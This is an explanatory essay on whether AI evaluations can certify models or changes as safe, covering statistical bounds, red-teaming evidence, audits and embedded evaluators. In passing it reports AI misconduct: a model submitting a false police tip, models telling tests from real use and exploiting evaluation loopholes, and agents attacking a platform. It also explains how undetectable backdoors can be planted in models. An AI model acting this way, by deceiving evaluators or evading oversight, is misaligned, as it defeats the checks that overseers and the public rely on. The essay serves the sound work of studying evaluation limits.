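# Whether AI evaluations can certify a model or a change as safe

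## What it means to certify a model or a change as safe

An AI evaluation is a test in which someone gives a model chosen inputs and scores its behaviour. Developers run evaluations before they release a new model or update an old one, and government institutes and independent groups run their own. In certification, an auditor, a regulator or the developer itself vouches that the system is safe, and other people rely on that conclusion without repeating the tests. Whether evaluations can support the conclusion depends on exactly what is being certified, and people use "certify" for at least three different claims.

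In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay proposing a US standards body for the most capable ("frontier") AI models. The body would be modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American securities brokers. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment protocol had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass it before deployment in the US. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and signs of deception in AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions), and the body would renew the tests perhaps every quarter. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) noted that the body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown.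 Deutscher's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026) reported that Hassabis hoped to launch it by the end of the year. A week after the essay appeared, Kahn (2026) saw momentum building behind the idea.

At a summit in Dublin on 14 October, Hassabis explicitly called for certification. Aristegui Noticias' *Google DeepMind pide estándares internacionales para el desarrollo y uso seguro* (2026) reports a call for a certification process that is dynamic, proportionate to the risks and quick to adapt. The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wanted "real and effective safety standards" like those in other industries. But nobody can show that a protocol is effective until someone has said what a pass should establish. Brinsa (2026), in *Safe, as They See It*, a commentary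 on the Dublin speeches, also raises the political worry that once deployment depends on a certificate, whoever issues it can decide which evidence counts.

### What an official could sign

Suppose an online retailer wants an AI agent to decide refund requests, 100,000 of them a day. Before switching the agent on, the retailer draws 3,000 recent requests at random, none of which the agent has seen, and asks experienced staff to work out the right answer to each. The agent then decides all 3,000 and makes no error. An evaluation like this, with no harmful decision in it, is a clean result. An official now has a form to sign, and might write any of these on it:

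- Every refund decision this agent makes will be safe.
- With 95% confidence, no more than about one in a thousand of its decisions on requests like these are harmful.
- The retailer followed a recognised standard when it built and tested the agent.

People use the word "certification" for three different things, which would usually be called strict, statistical and procedural certification. A strict certificate concerns every decision, a statistical one concerns an average, and a procedural one concerns an organisation, so evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

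The statistics are valid only if the 3,000 cases are independent, which can be hard to arrange with agents. Each step of an agent's run depends on the steps before it, as *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) points out, so 3,000 steps from thirty long sessions do not count as 3,000 independent cases. The retailer avoids this problem by starting a new session for every request.

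### Decisions, specifications and ground truth

A decision is one output or action that can be right or wrong, safe or harmful. In the retailer's case, it is paying or refusing one refund. A specification states precisely which decisions are acceptable. *Lumos* (2025), a paper on certifying language-model systems, defines a specification as a mathematical expression of desirable behaviour. The retailer has only a refund policy, which someone still has to make precise.

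Ground truth is the correct verdict on a particular decision, and a specification alone does not provide it. For example, a policy may grant a refund for any kettle that arrived broken, but the correct verdict on a customer's claim also depends on whether their kettle did arrive broken.

Specifications can also have gaps. Brinsa describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. It found a police tip form about an unsolved killing and submitted a false sighting. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting a form. A reviewer who applied the list literally might well have approved the submission.

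Every score therefore depends on who or what judges the outputs. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), which derives formal bounds on the probability of harmful outputs, relies on a "safety oracle" to judge each output. The retailer's oracle is its staff, and if they fail to recognise some type of fraud, the agent can fall for it throughout the test without a failure being recorded. The resulting bound then describes agreement with the staff rather than safety.

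### Every case, or the average case

Let X be the range of requests that a certificate covers, and let h(x) equal 1 if the agent's decision on request x is harmful and 0 if it is safe. Strict certification is the claim that

h(x) = 0 for every x in X.

One counterexample in X makes the claim false. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same request can get different answers. The claim has to hold for every answer the agent could give.

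Statistical certification needs a further ingredient, a mix of inputs D, which fixes how often each kind of request turns up. The harm rate r is the share of decisions that are harmful under a stated scoring rule and a stated mix, which makes it the average of h(x) over requests drawn from D. The claim is that

r ≤ ε, with confidence 1 − δ,

where ε is the bound and δ is the tolerated chance that an unlucky sample produces a false one. *Lumos* takes this route because the possible prompts are too many to test one by one. Its recipe is to draw N prompts independently from D, count how many responses are acceptable, and turn the two numbers into an interval that contains the true rate with probability 1 − δ. For a clean run of 3,000, the upper limit comes to about 0.1% at 95% confidence.

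Suppose the agent pays any customer who cites a certain consumer-protection rule, even when the rule does not apply, and that one request in 10,000 cites it wrongly. The harm rate is 0.01%, a tenth of the bound, so the statistical certificate is true. The strict certificate is false, because the agent makes about ten wrong payments a day. The retailer's test of 3,000 random requests was likely to miss the flaw, since the chance that it included none of the bad requests is 0.9999 to the power 3,000, or about 74%.

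The average also changes when the mix of requests changes. If the trick becomes widely known and one request in twenty uses it, the agent makes 5,000 harmful payments a day, even though the agent itself has not changed. A strict certificate would still hold, because an agent that does no harm on any x in X has a harm rate of zero under any mix of those inputs. But a harm rate of zero under D is not enough for a strict certificate, because the agent could still cause harm on requests that D never produces.

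Technical papers often use "certified" in the statistical sense. *C-SafeGen* (2026) has "certified safe" in its title, and its first theorem shows that the system's true risk stays under a computed bound with probability at least 1 − δ. A second theorem covers a whole set of system settings at once by dividing δ among them. This is sensible because a developer who tries many settings and keeps those that pass will eventually keep one that passed by luck. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) likewise uses "safety guarantee" to mean a bound on the probability of failure within a stated domain. The certificate doesn't cover inputs outside that domain, so the developer needs a separate way to flag them.

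### Following a standard

*Bounding the Black Box* contrasts its guarantee with risk management that concerns process. Procedural certification falls into the second category, including certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. A retailer could keep every record and hold every review that a standard requires and still run an agent with a high harm rate.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers' published plans for managing severe risks. One developer had committed to having a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations and planned mitigations in place by the time it deployed models beyond the current frontier in coding, but it scored 0% for evidence that its assurance processes were sufficient.

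The statistical claim still depends on procedure, because the retailer must have drawn its 3,000 requests at random and kept them away from the agent. An outsider can hardly know that without inspecting how the retailer worked. So the official can sign the statistical sentence if the sampling was honest and the staff's verdicts were right, and can sign the procedural sentence after an inspection. Three thousand clean cases don't justify signing the strict sentence.

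### Safe for what, and with which permissions

Even the statistical sentence means little until someone says what the agent is for. In a discussion published by Chatham House (2025), Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant, head of safety at the AI company Cohere, argued that risk always has to be considered within a deployment context. Permissions are a large part of that context. Brinsa compares the same model as an assistant that drafts an email for review and as an agent that may send the email, open attachments and execute instructions on connected systems. The refund agent might recommend a verdict to a clerk or move the money itself, and the 3,000 test cases would give the same score either way.

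Certification also depends on how much harm someone is willing to tolerate. At the limit of 0.1%, the agent could make 100 harmful decisions a day. If each costs €20, the daily cost is €2,000, which the retailer may consider well worth paying. No hospital would accept the same rate of harm from an agent that set insulin doses.

The position paper *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) separates the descriptive claim that a model scored a certain percentage on a benchmark from the normative claim that it is safe enough. Tests can provide the score, but a person has to decide what counts as safe enough. If a certificate doesn't state that decision, readers have to guess what it was.

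### Certifying a change

A change is any alteration to a tested system, including its weights (the numbers a model acquires in training), instructions, tools, permissions or surroundings. The definition is wide because any of these alterations can invalidate a certificate. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) derives certificates for models that judge another model's outputs. These certificates hold only if the judged model's weights, its procedure for picking words, its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives) and the distribution of prompts all stay the same between certification and use. A change that alters the certified distribution requires computing the certificate again. The retailer can keep the weights, procedure and instructions fixed, but it can't fix the distribution of prompts, because customers will write quite differently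 after a product recall.

Brinsa similarly concludes that approval should apply to a documented combination of model, permitted actions and protective controls, and that it should be reviewed again if a supposedly contained agent turns out to have internet access, even if the weights haven't changed.

Certifying a change can also mean two things. The official may vouch for the altered system from scratch, or may vouch only that the alteration made nothing worse. The comparison can miss new failures, though it looks easier. Suppose the agent errs on five cases in a larger test before an update and on five after it. The harm rate is the same, but the five may be entirely different requests, and customers whose refunds used to go through now lose their money. The update would then be no worse on average but worse in some cases, which is the same distinction as between statistical and strict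 certification.

### Four views

Broadly, people hold four views about what should back a certificate. Some would certify on test results, provided that the tests are rigorous and the certificate states its limits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside assessment of leading AI companies, leans toward this view. Others hold that no set of tests can certify safety. They can cite the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which warns that dangerous capabilities could go undetected because models now more commonly tell tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A third group wants proven guarantees like those in *Controllable AI* (2026), which hold for any distribution of prompts but have not yet been extended from a single feature or layer to a full system. The fourth group would check each decision instead of vouching for the model.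 In *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (2026), a separate engine approves or refuses every design that a model proposes. When Gemini and Llama were each given 25 impossible goals, the engine approved none of their designs.

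## The case for certifying on test results

People who would certify AI systems on test results argue that AI shouldn't have to be proven incapable of causing harm, since no drug or aircraft has ever met that standard. Regulators license a medicine when they judge, on adequate evidence, that its risk is acceptable, and people rely on that judgement knowing that a few patients will react badly. Similarly, aviation authorities accept a passenger aircraft design when a catastrophic failure is improbable enough, conventionally about one in a billion flight hours.

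*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) develops the comparison with medicine. Early drug regulators treated small trials with no observed harm as evidence of safety. Thalidomide and other failures led to the modern requirement for trials with enough power, meaning a good chance of detecting a real harm. Regulators kept using trials, but concluded that a trial supports a claim in proportion to its power. Kaur proposes the same rule for red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. Kaur works at a security company's research lab, but anyone can check the paper's arithmetic.

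On this view, the official gives up on the strict certificate for the retailer's refund agent and signs the statistical one. The official then needs a way to turn a clean test result into a bound on the agent's failure rate, and a reason to believe that the retailer ran the test as it described.

### From a clean result to a bound

If the agent's true harm rate is p, a randomly drawn case comes out clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent cases all come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The official looks for the harm rate at which a clean result would be a one-in-twenty event:

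(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three, which Kaur credits to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand titled "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?" For n = 3,000 it gives an upper bound of 0.1%, so the test result is compatible with up to 100 wrong decisions a day.

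The agent may well be much better than that, but the test separates good agents from mediocre ones rather poorly. An agent that makes 100 errors a day would pass with a clean result 5% of the time, one that makes 50 would pass 22% of the time, and one that makes ten would pass 74% of the time.

The 95% means that an official who always calculates the bound this way will set it too low in at most one test in twenty. It is not the probability that this agent's harm rate is below 0.1%. To calculate that, the official would also have to estimate how plausible higher rates were before the test.

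The calculation also assumes only one test. The retailer might instead patch the agent after each error and test again on fresh cases until it gets a clean result. If the patches leave the harm rate at 0.1%, the agent still has a 40% chance of a clean result within ten tests.

### How many clean cases are enough

Kaur also works backwards from an unacceptable harm rate to the number of clean cases needed to rule it out. Kaur calls a clean result from a model with that harm rate a false certification. The table gives the number of independent clean cases needed to keep the chance of this below 5%. Its last two columns instead base the standard on how far a clean result should shift the odds between the unacceptable rate and a rate half as high.

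| Harm rate to rule out | False certification below 5% | Odds shift tenfold | Odds shift a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The retailer's 3,000 cases are five more than the 5% standard requires for a harm rate of 0.1%. They don't meet the other two standards, because they shift the odds between harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% by a factor of only about 4.5.

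Which column applies depends on how serious a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds and regards an unsafe release as a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. That regulator needs a hundredfold shift, which takes 9,204 clean cases for a harm rate of 0.1%. The official who certifies the refund agent might accept less, and the hospital that wants to automate insulin doses should probably require more.

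Kaur applies the same arithmetic to eight public evaluation suites. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to rule out a harm rate of 1%, and a clean result on it gives an upper bound of 0.57%. But a model with a harm rate of 0.1% would get a clean result on AdvBench 59% of the time. Even the largest of the eight suites, with 2,100 items, would pass such a model 12% of the time. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless: they are adequate for common harms and orders of magnitude too small for rare ones. The harm rates in these calculations are assumptions, because few developers have published measured ones. (Comparing two versions of a model takes far more cases than bounding the harm rate of one.)

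Kaur finds that with 520 prompts and a harm rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. Both results point towards a lower harm rate, because a model with a rate of 1% should fail about five times in 520 prompts. The finding therefore doesn't show that evidence of safety can outweigh evidence of harm.

### When cases resemble one another

All these numbers depend on the test cases being independent, which they rarely are. Test writers tend to write a few dozen templates and paraphrase each one many times. A model that handles one paraphrase will probably handle the next, so the second adds less information than the first.

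Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics. If the cases come in clusters of m, and ρ measures how strongly results within a cluster go together (0 for not at all, 1 for perfectly), the effective number of cases is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With clusters of 25 and a ρ of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. If the retailer had built its 3,000 cases from 120 kinds of complaint with 25 paraphrases each, they would be worth about 880 independent cases, and the bound would rise from 0.1% to about 0.34%, or 340 wrong decisions a day. Kaur treats the formula as a first approximation, but clustering always makes a misleading clean result more likely.

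Running the same prompt several times also creates clusters. In its 2023 model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that the model had given a response worse than a fixed refusal on four of 328 held-out prompts. Counted by prompt, the 95% interval for that rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not publish how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate of harmful responses, which is the rate that matters to users. Kaur proposes a reporting template that would prevent this omission.

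*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured how consistently current models answer questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions form 136 families of four. The questions in a family need the same skill and differ only in details such as names, order or layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

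The five best models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try. When a model had to answer all four questions in a family of near-copies correctly on four runs each, the average for those five fell to 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of them, scored 97.8% on one try, 97.5% when it had to get the same question right four times, and 92.4% on whole families. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 95.6%, 93.8% and 80.5% on the same three measures. Repeating a question lowered these models' scores only slightly, and most of the drop came from also asking its near-copies.

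Kelly and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's failures on the four questions in a family, even though the questions all test the same skill. If those failures were unrelated, Gemini 4 Carbon would have scored 77.4% on whole families, not far below its actual 80.5%. In one family on spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. That question accounted for 78 failures in 108 runs, and the other three together for 11 failures in 324. A tester who chose one of the other three would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

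The percentages don't estimate how often these models err in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model on a calibration panel had answered wrongly. People also made mistakes, with 91% of their answers correct on the original question in each family. The useful result for certification is that a model can answer a question correctly once and still get it wrong when it is reworded. The agent may refuse a bogus claim in the test and pay a slightly reworded version the next day.

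The retailer's bound still holds, because the harm rate is an average over requests and over the agent's random choices, and one run on each of 3,000 random requests samples both. But the bound gives little protection against a customer who can try again. If the agent wrongly pays a bogus claim 5% of the time, and each attempt is independent, someone who submits it in twenty different wordings has a 64% chance of getting paid at least once.

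The same study gives realistic values for ρ, between 0.09 and 0.20 among the top 12 models. At those values, 3,000 cases in families of four would be equivalent to about 1,900 to 2,400 independent ones. That loss is tolerable, but large clusters would reduce the number much further.

### Searching for the flaw

A retailer that has too few test cases might hire someone with experience of refund fraud to spend a day trying to extract money from the agent, instead of adding more cases of the same kind. Kaur shows that such a search can provide as much evidence as thousands of random prompts, if it separates safe systems from unsafe ones.

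If the expert succeeds 90% of the time against an agent with a serious weakness, and appears to succeed 10% of the time against a sound one, then one failed attack shifts the odds ninefold towards soundness, because attacks fail 10% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second. Two independent failures shift the odds 81-fold. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to shift the odds ninefold towards a harm rate of 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

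The strength of the evidence from a failed attack depends on the gap between the two success rates. An attack that works 90% of the time on weak agents and 85% of the time on sound ones multiplies the odds that an agent is sound by only 1.5 each time it fails. Five such failures provide less evidence than one failure of the better attack. Kaur therefore considers the attack success rate, which red-teamers often report, a poor guide to how informative a test is.

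These success rates are illustrations, and real ones are hard to get. To measure the first, testers need a positive control, a system known to have the weakness. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their attacks on these models succeed. The retailer could plant a flaw in a copy of its agent and see whether the expert finds it. The result would be much more informative about flaws like the planted one than about others. It would also overstate how well the search works if the real agent behaves differently when it recognises a test.

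Trials are also easy to miscount. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the one before, has run one trial, not a hundred. A second trial has to start from scratch, preferably with a different expert.

### Concluding that a capability is absent

Evaluators of frontier models often ask whether a model can do something dangerous at all, such as plan a cyberattack. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) states the then usual position that a success proves the model has the capability but sets only a lower bound on its abilities, and that nobody can be certain how far its real abilities exceed that bound.

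In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi make the claim that a capability is absent testable by restating it as a claim about a rate. They set a threshold, run independent trials and ask whether the results justify concluding that the model's success rate is below it. This is a smaller claim, since a model with a low success rate under one way of testing may have a higher rate under another. Kaur agrees that no number of clean trials shows that a model is incapable of something under every possible method of eliciting it. But a policy can name a threshold and a method, and then the claim has a definite answer. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations were too small to support their negative findings at the thresholds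 implied by the accompanying policy claims.

They also propose a sequential test, in which the evaluator updates a running score after every trial and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough either way. When the capability really is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed test, which always runs to its planned end.

For the refund agent, the score could be the odds for a harm rate of 0.1% against one of 0.01%. The score starts at 1, and is multiplied by about 0.9991 for every clean case and by 10 for every error. The agent passes if the score falls to 1/19 and fails if it reaches 19, which keeps the chances of wrongly passing or wrongly failing it at roughly 5% each. An agent with no errors passes after about 3,270 cases. One error adds about 2,560 cases to the test, and an agent that makes two errors near the start fails.

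The sequential test takes slightly longer than the retailer's plan when nothing goes wrong. But the retailer's plan allows no errors in 3,000 cases, so even a good agent, with a harm rate of only 0.01%, fails it 26% of the time. A fixed-size test that protected both customers and good agents would need around 6,300 cases and allow two errors. The sequential test gives about the same protection and takes roughly 4,000 cases on average for the good agent. The stopping rule has to be set before the first trial, because a retailer that checks results as they come in and stops whenever they look good will certify bad agents far more often than it thinks.

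Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also correct for testing several capabilities at once. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, again divides the tolerated chance of error among the tests. An evaluator ruling out a rate of 0.1% for each of ten capabilities then needs 5,296 clean trials per capability instead of 2,995.

### Who vouches for the test

None of this helps a reader who can't tell whether the developer sampled honestly, counted every failure or tested the model it released. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that independent auditors check these things with access to non-public information, and that each audit carry one of four assurance levels.

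| Level | What auditors can see | Length and estimated cost | What could still escape them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Outputs from several versions of a model, plus a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Capabilities that take skill to elicit; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Some model internals, samples of logs, safety documents, staff interviews | Months; $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
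| 3, high | All models in full, with continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Years; several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
| 4, very high | All of this, plus verified hardware, tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections by several teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

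The proposal recommends level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. When the proposal was published in January 2026, level 3 looked very difficult at best, and level 4 looked infeasible.

The assurance levels mostly reflect how much auditors have to rely on the company's word. They don't specify how small a harm rate the tests could have detected. The proposal's example of a level 1 conclusion is that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This conclusion includes no threshold or number of trials, so the arithmetic above can't be applied to it. A useful certificate would need both an assurance level and a bound on the harm rate.

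*Frontier AI Auditing* also warns that an audit can be right about what it examined and still mislead. A company's public model may be well controlled while an internal version with wider permissions goes unaudited. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming against their developers, makes a similar point about timing in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside evaluators have often received only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

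Two companies have since moved in this direction. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, now had "employee-like access". Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require redactions.

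METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

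Anthropic redacted nothing from an earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), even though the terms at the time let it veto publication. But the reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report. In the later review, deeper access gave METR better grounds for its conclusions, but readers saw less of the evidence.

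OpenAI's programme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them and whether anyone would notice. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

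Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* openly states the pilot's limits and describes the access Transluce's staff get as "not comparable" to an employee's. They have six weeks, a handful of models and a selection of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, and the complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

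Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-like access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers were disappointed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

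A defender of certification on test results can accept most of these complaints. Patients rely on a regulator to read the trial data behind their medicines. The comparison holds only if somebody independent has seen everything that matters and can refuse approval. METR comes fairly close to meeting the first condition at Anthropic, but none of these assessors can block a release.

### Rates too small to test

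Aircraft are a weaker precedent for certifying on test results than they first appear, because very low failure rates take too long to demonstrate by testing. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system fails at most once in a billion hours takes three billion hours of testing without a failure. A single test rig would need about 342,000 years, and a thousand rigs running in parallel would need about 342.

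Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical testing cannot establish such failure rates. They also rejected the approach of having separate teams write versions of a program and relying on the versions to fail independently. If two programs each fail once in a thousand cases and their failures are unrelated, both fail on the same case only once in a million. But programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and engineers would need about three million cases without a joint failure to confirm the one-in-a-million figure by testing. The same objection applies to a retailer that hopes to reach a very low harm rate by having a second AI model check the first.

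Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that someone who knows only that a system has run for a certain time without failure should give it roughly even odds of running that long again without failure. The retailer's agent handles 3,000 requests in about 43 minutes, so based on the test alone, it has about a 50% chance of getting through its next 43 minutes without an error and about a 3% chance of getting through a whole day. Someone can be more optimistic only if they have reasons beyond the test to trust the agent.

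In aviation, much of the additional assurance comes from analysing the design and strictly controlling how engineers write and review the software. Such evidence is scarcer for a model that learned its behaviour in training.

Kaur argues that developers should stop building larger benchmarks and look for other evidence once a harm is rarer than about one in 72,000 trials. Below that rate, a clean result from at most 100,000 independent trials can't even double the odds in favour of safety, meaning a rate half as high. Nobody has good measurements of how often models help with biological or nuclear weapons, so Kaur neither claims nor rules out that such help is this rare. A more discriminating search can move the limit, provided that somebody can show how well it discriminates.

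The refund agent is near the limit of what testing can certify. To certify that it makes no more than one wrong decision a day, the retailer would need about 300,000 test cases without an error. That is three days of requests, with a correct answer worked out for each, which is expensive but conceivable. For a model that handles a billion requests a day, certifying the same limit would take three billion cases.

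## The case that no set of tests can certify safety

People who argue that tests cannot certify safety are talking about the strict certificate, which allows no harmful decision at all, and about claims of the same form, such as the claim that nobody can get a model to help build a weapon. Their argument begins with a point of logic that would apply to any system with too many possible inputs to test.

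### From passed tests to untested inputs

The retailer has checked its refund agent on 3,000 requests. A second agent could behave exactly like the first, except that it pays any claim quoting one particular twelve-digit order number. Unless that number appears in the test, both agents get the same clean result. The second doesn't deserve a strict certificate, so the clean result isn't enough to show that the first does. The same argument applies to any finite set of passed tests that leaves out a possible input, because another model could give the same answers on those tests and fail on that input.

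Testing everything would solve the problem, and for some systems it is possible. If customers applied on a form with twelve yes-or-no boxes, and an ordinary program gave each combination a fixed answer, 4,096 tests would cover every request. A clean result on all of them would establish the strict claim. A language model, however, reads free text, which it receives as tokens (words or pieces of words). With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of prompts exactly 100 tokens long is

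100,000^100 = 10^500.

A tester who had run a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10^27. Nearly all of the 10^500 possible prompts are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, 10^100 prompts would remain.

So tests can establish the strict claim only with an added assumption about how the model behaves between the tested inputs. Such assumptions can do a great deal of work. If one quantity is known to depend on another in a straight line, two measurements settle every other value. The retailer would need something comparable, perhaps that an agent which decides a request correctly will also decide every rewording of it correctly. The results of *Humanity's First Exam* count against that particular assumption, because models that got a question right sometimes failed a near-copy of it. The retailer could test the assumption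 on its own agent, but that would only add more finite tests. (The bound from a clean result needs only fair sampling, because it claims less.)

The agent with the secret order number is contrived, but a flaw doesn't have to be so exotic. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers models with a trigger that is rare in tests and common in use, such as a self-driving car that was seldom tested in snow and is sold to someone in a snowy region. If the trigger has frequency ε in the tests and δ in use, and raises the expected harm per decision by L, then any estimate of the harm in use based on m random tests has an average error of at least

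(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

when the tester has no idea whether the model is a flawed one or a safe one. Suppose a trick that always fools the agent appears in one test request in 20,000, and later in one real request in twenty. After 3,000 tests, the average error is at least 1.1 percentage points, or more than 1,000 decisions a day.

Srivastava also considers testers who choose each query based on earlier answers. If the triggers are scattered among the inputs as if at random, choosing queries this way doesn't improve the tester's chance of hitting one. But triggers scattered like that are as rare in use as in tests, so the guaranteed error in the refund example falls to about one decision a day. A trigger can be both hard for such a tester to find and common in use only if somebody holds a secret that the tester lacks.

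### Backdoors that no test can find

Cryptography can provide such a secret. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank checks the model's accuracy on applications the firm has never seen. A dishonest firm could still have planted a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by changing it slightly.

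Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the firm can plant a backdoor in any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) so that nobody without the key can feasibly find an input on which the altered model and the original differ. Running more tests or choosing them cleverly doesn't help. The proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that nobody can forge digital signatures in a reasonable amount of time. A second method hides the backdoor even from someone who can inspect the weights and the training data, but the proofs for it cover only certain simple kinds of model.

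This means a dishonest supplier could actually build the imagined second agent. It doesn't show that honest training produces such backdoors, and the attacker's means of access to the model matters. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies attackers who can influence training only through the labels on poisoned examples. If training installs the trigger, the model has learned to recognise it, and a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the process and learn it too. If the trigger is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way.

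In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction. But reconstruction requires examples of the trigger, so a retailer that has none cannot do it.

Sometimes a defender can remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that does sums and gets a random 15% of them wrong. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two answers. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. Repeating this with fresh random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gets x + y wrong when asked for it directly.

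The trick depends on knowing how sums relate to one another. The paper proves similar results for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or one other mathematically simple class. Nobody has shown that correct refund decisions take any of these forms, so the retailer can't yet use this defence.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

A verifier might read a model's code instead of testing its answers. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, limits what this can achieve. It covers any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack, such as never causing harm. For any such property, no single procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether that program has it.

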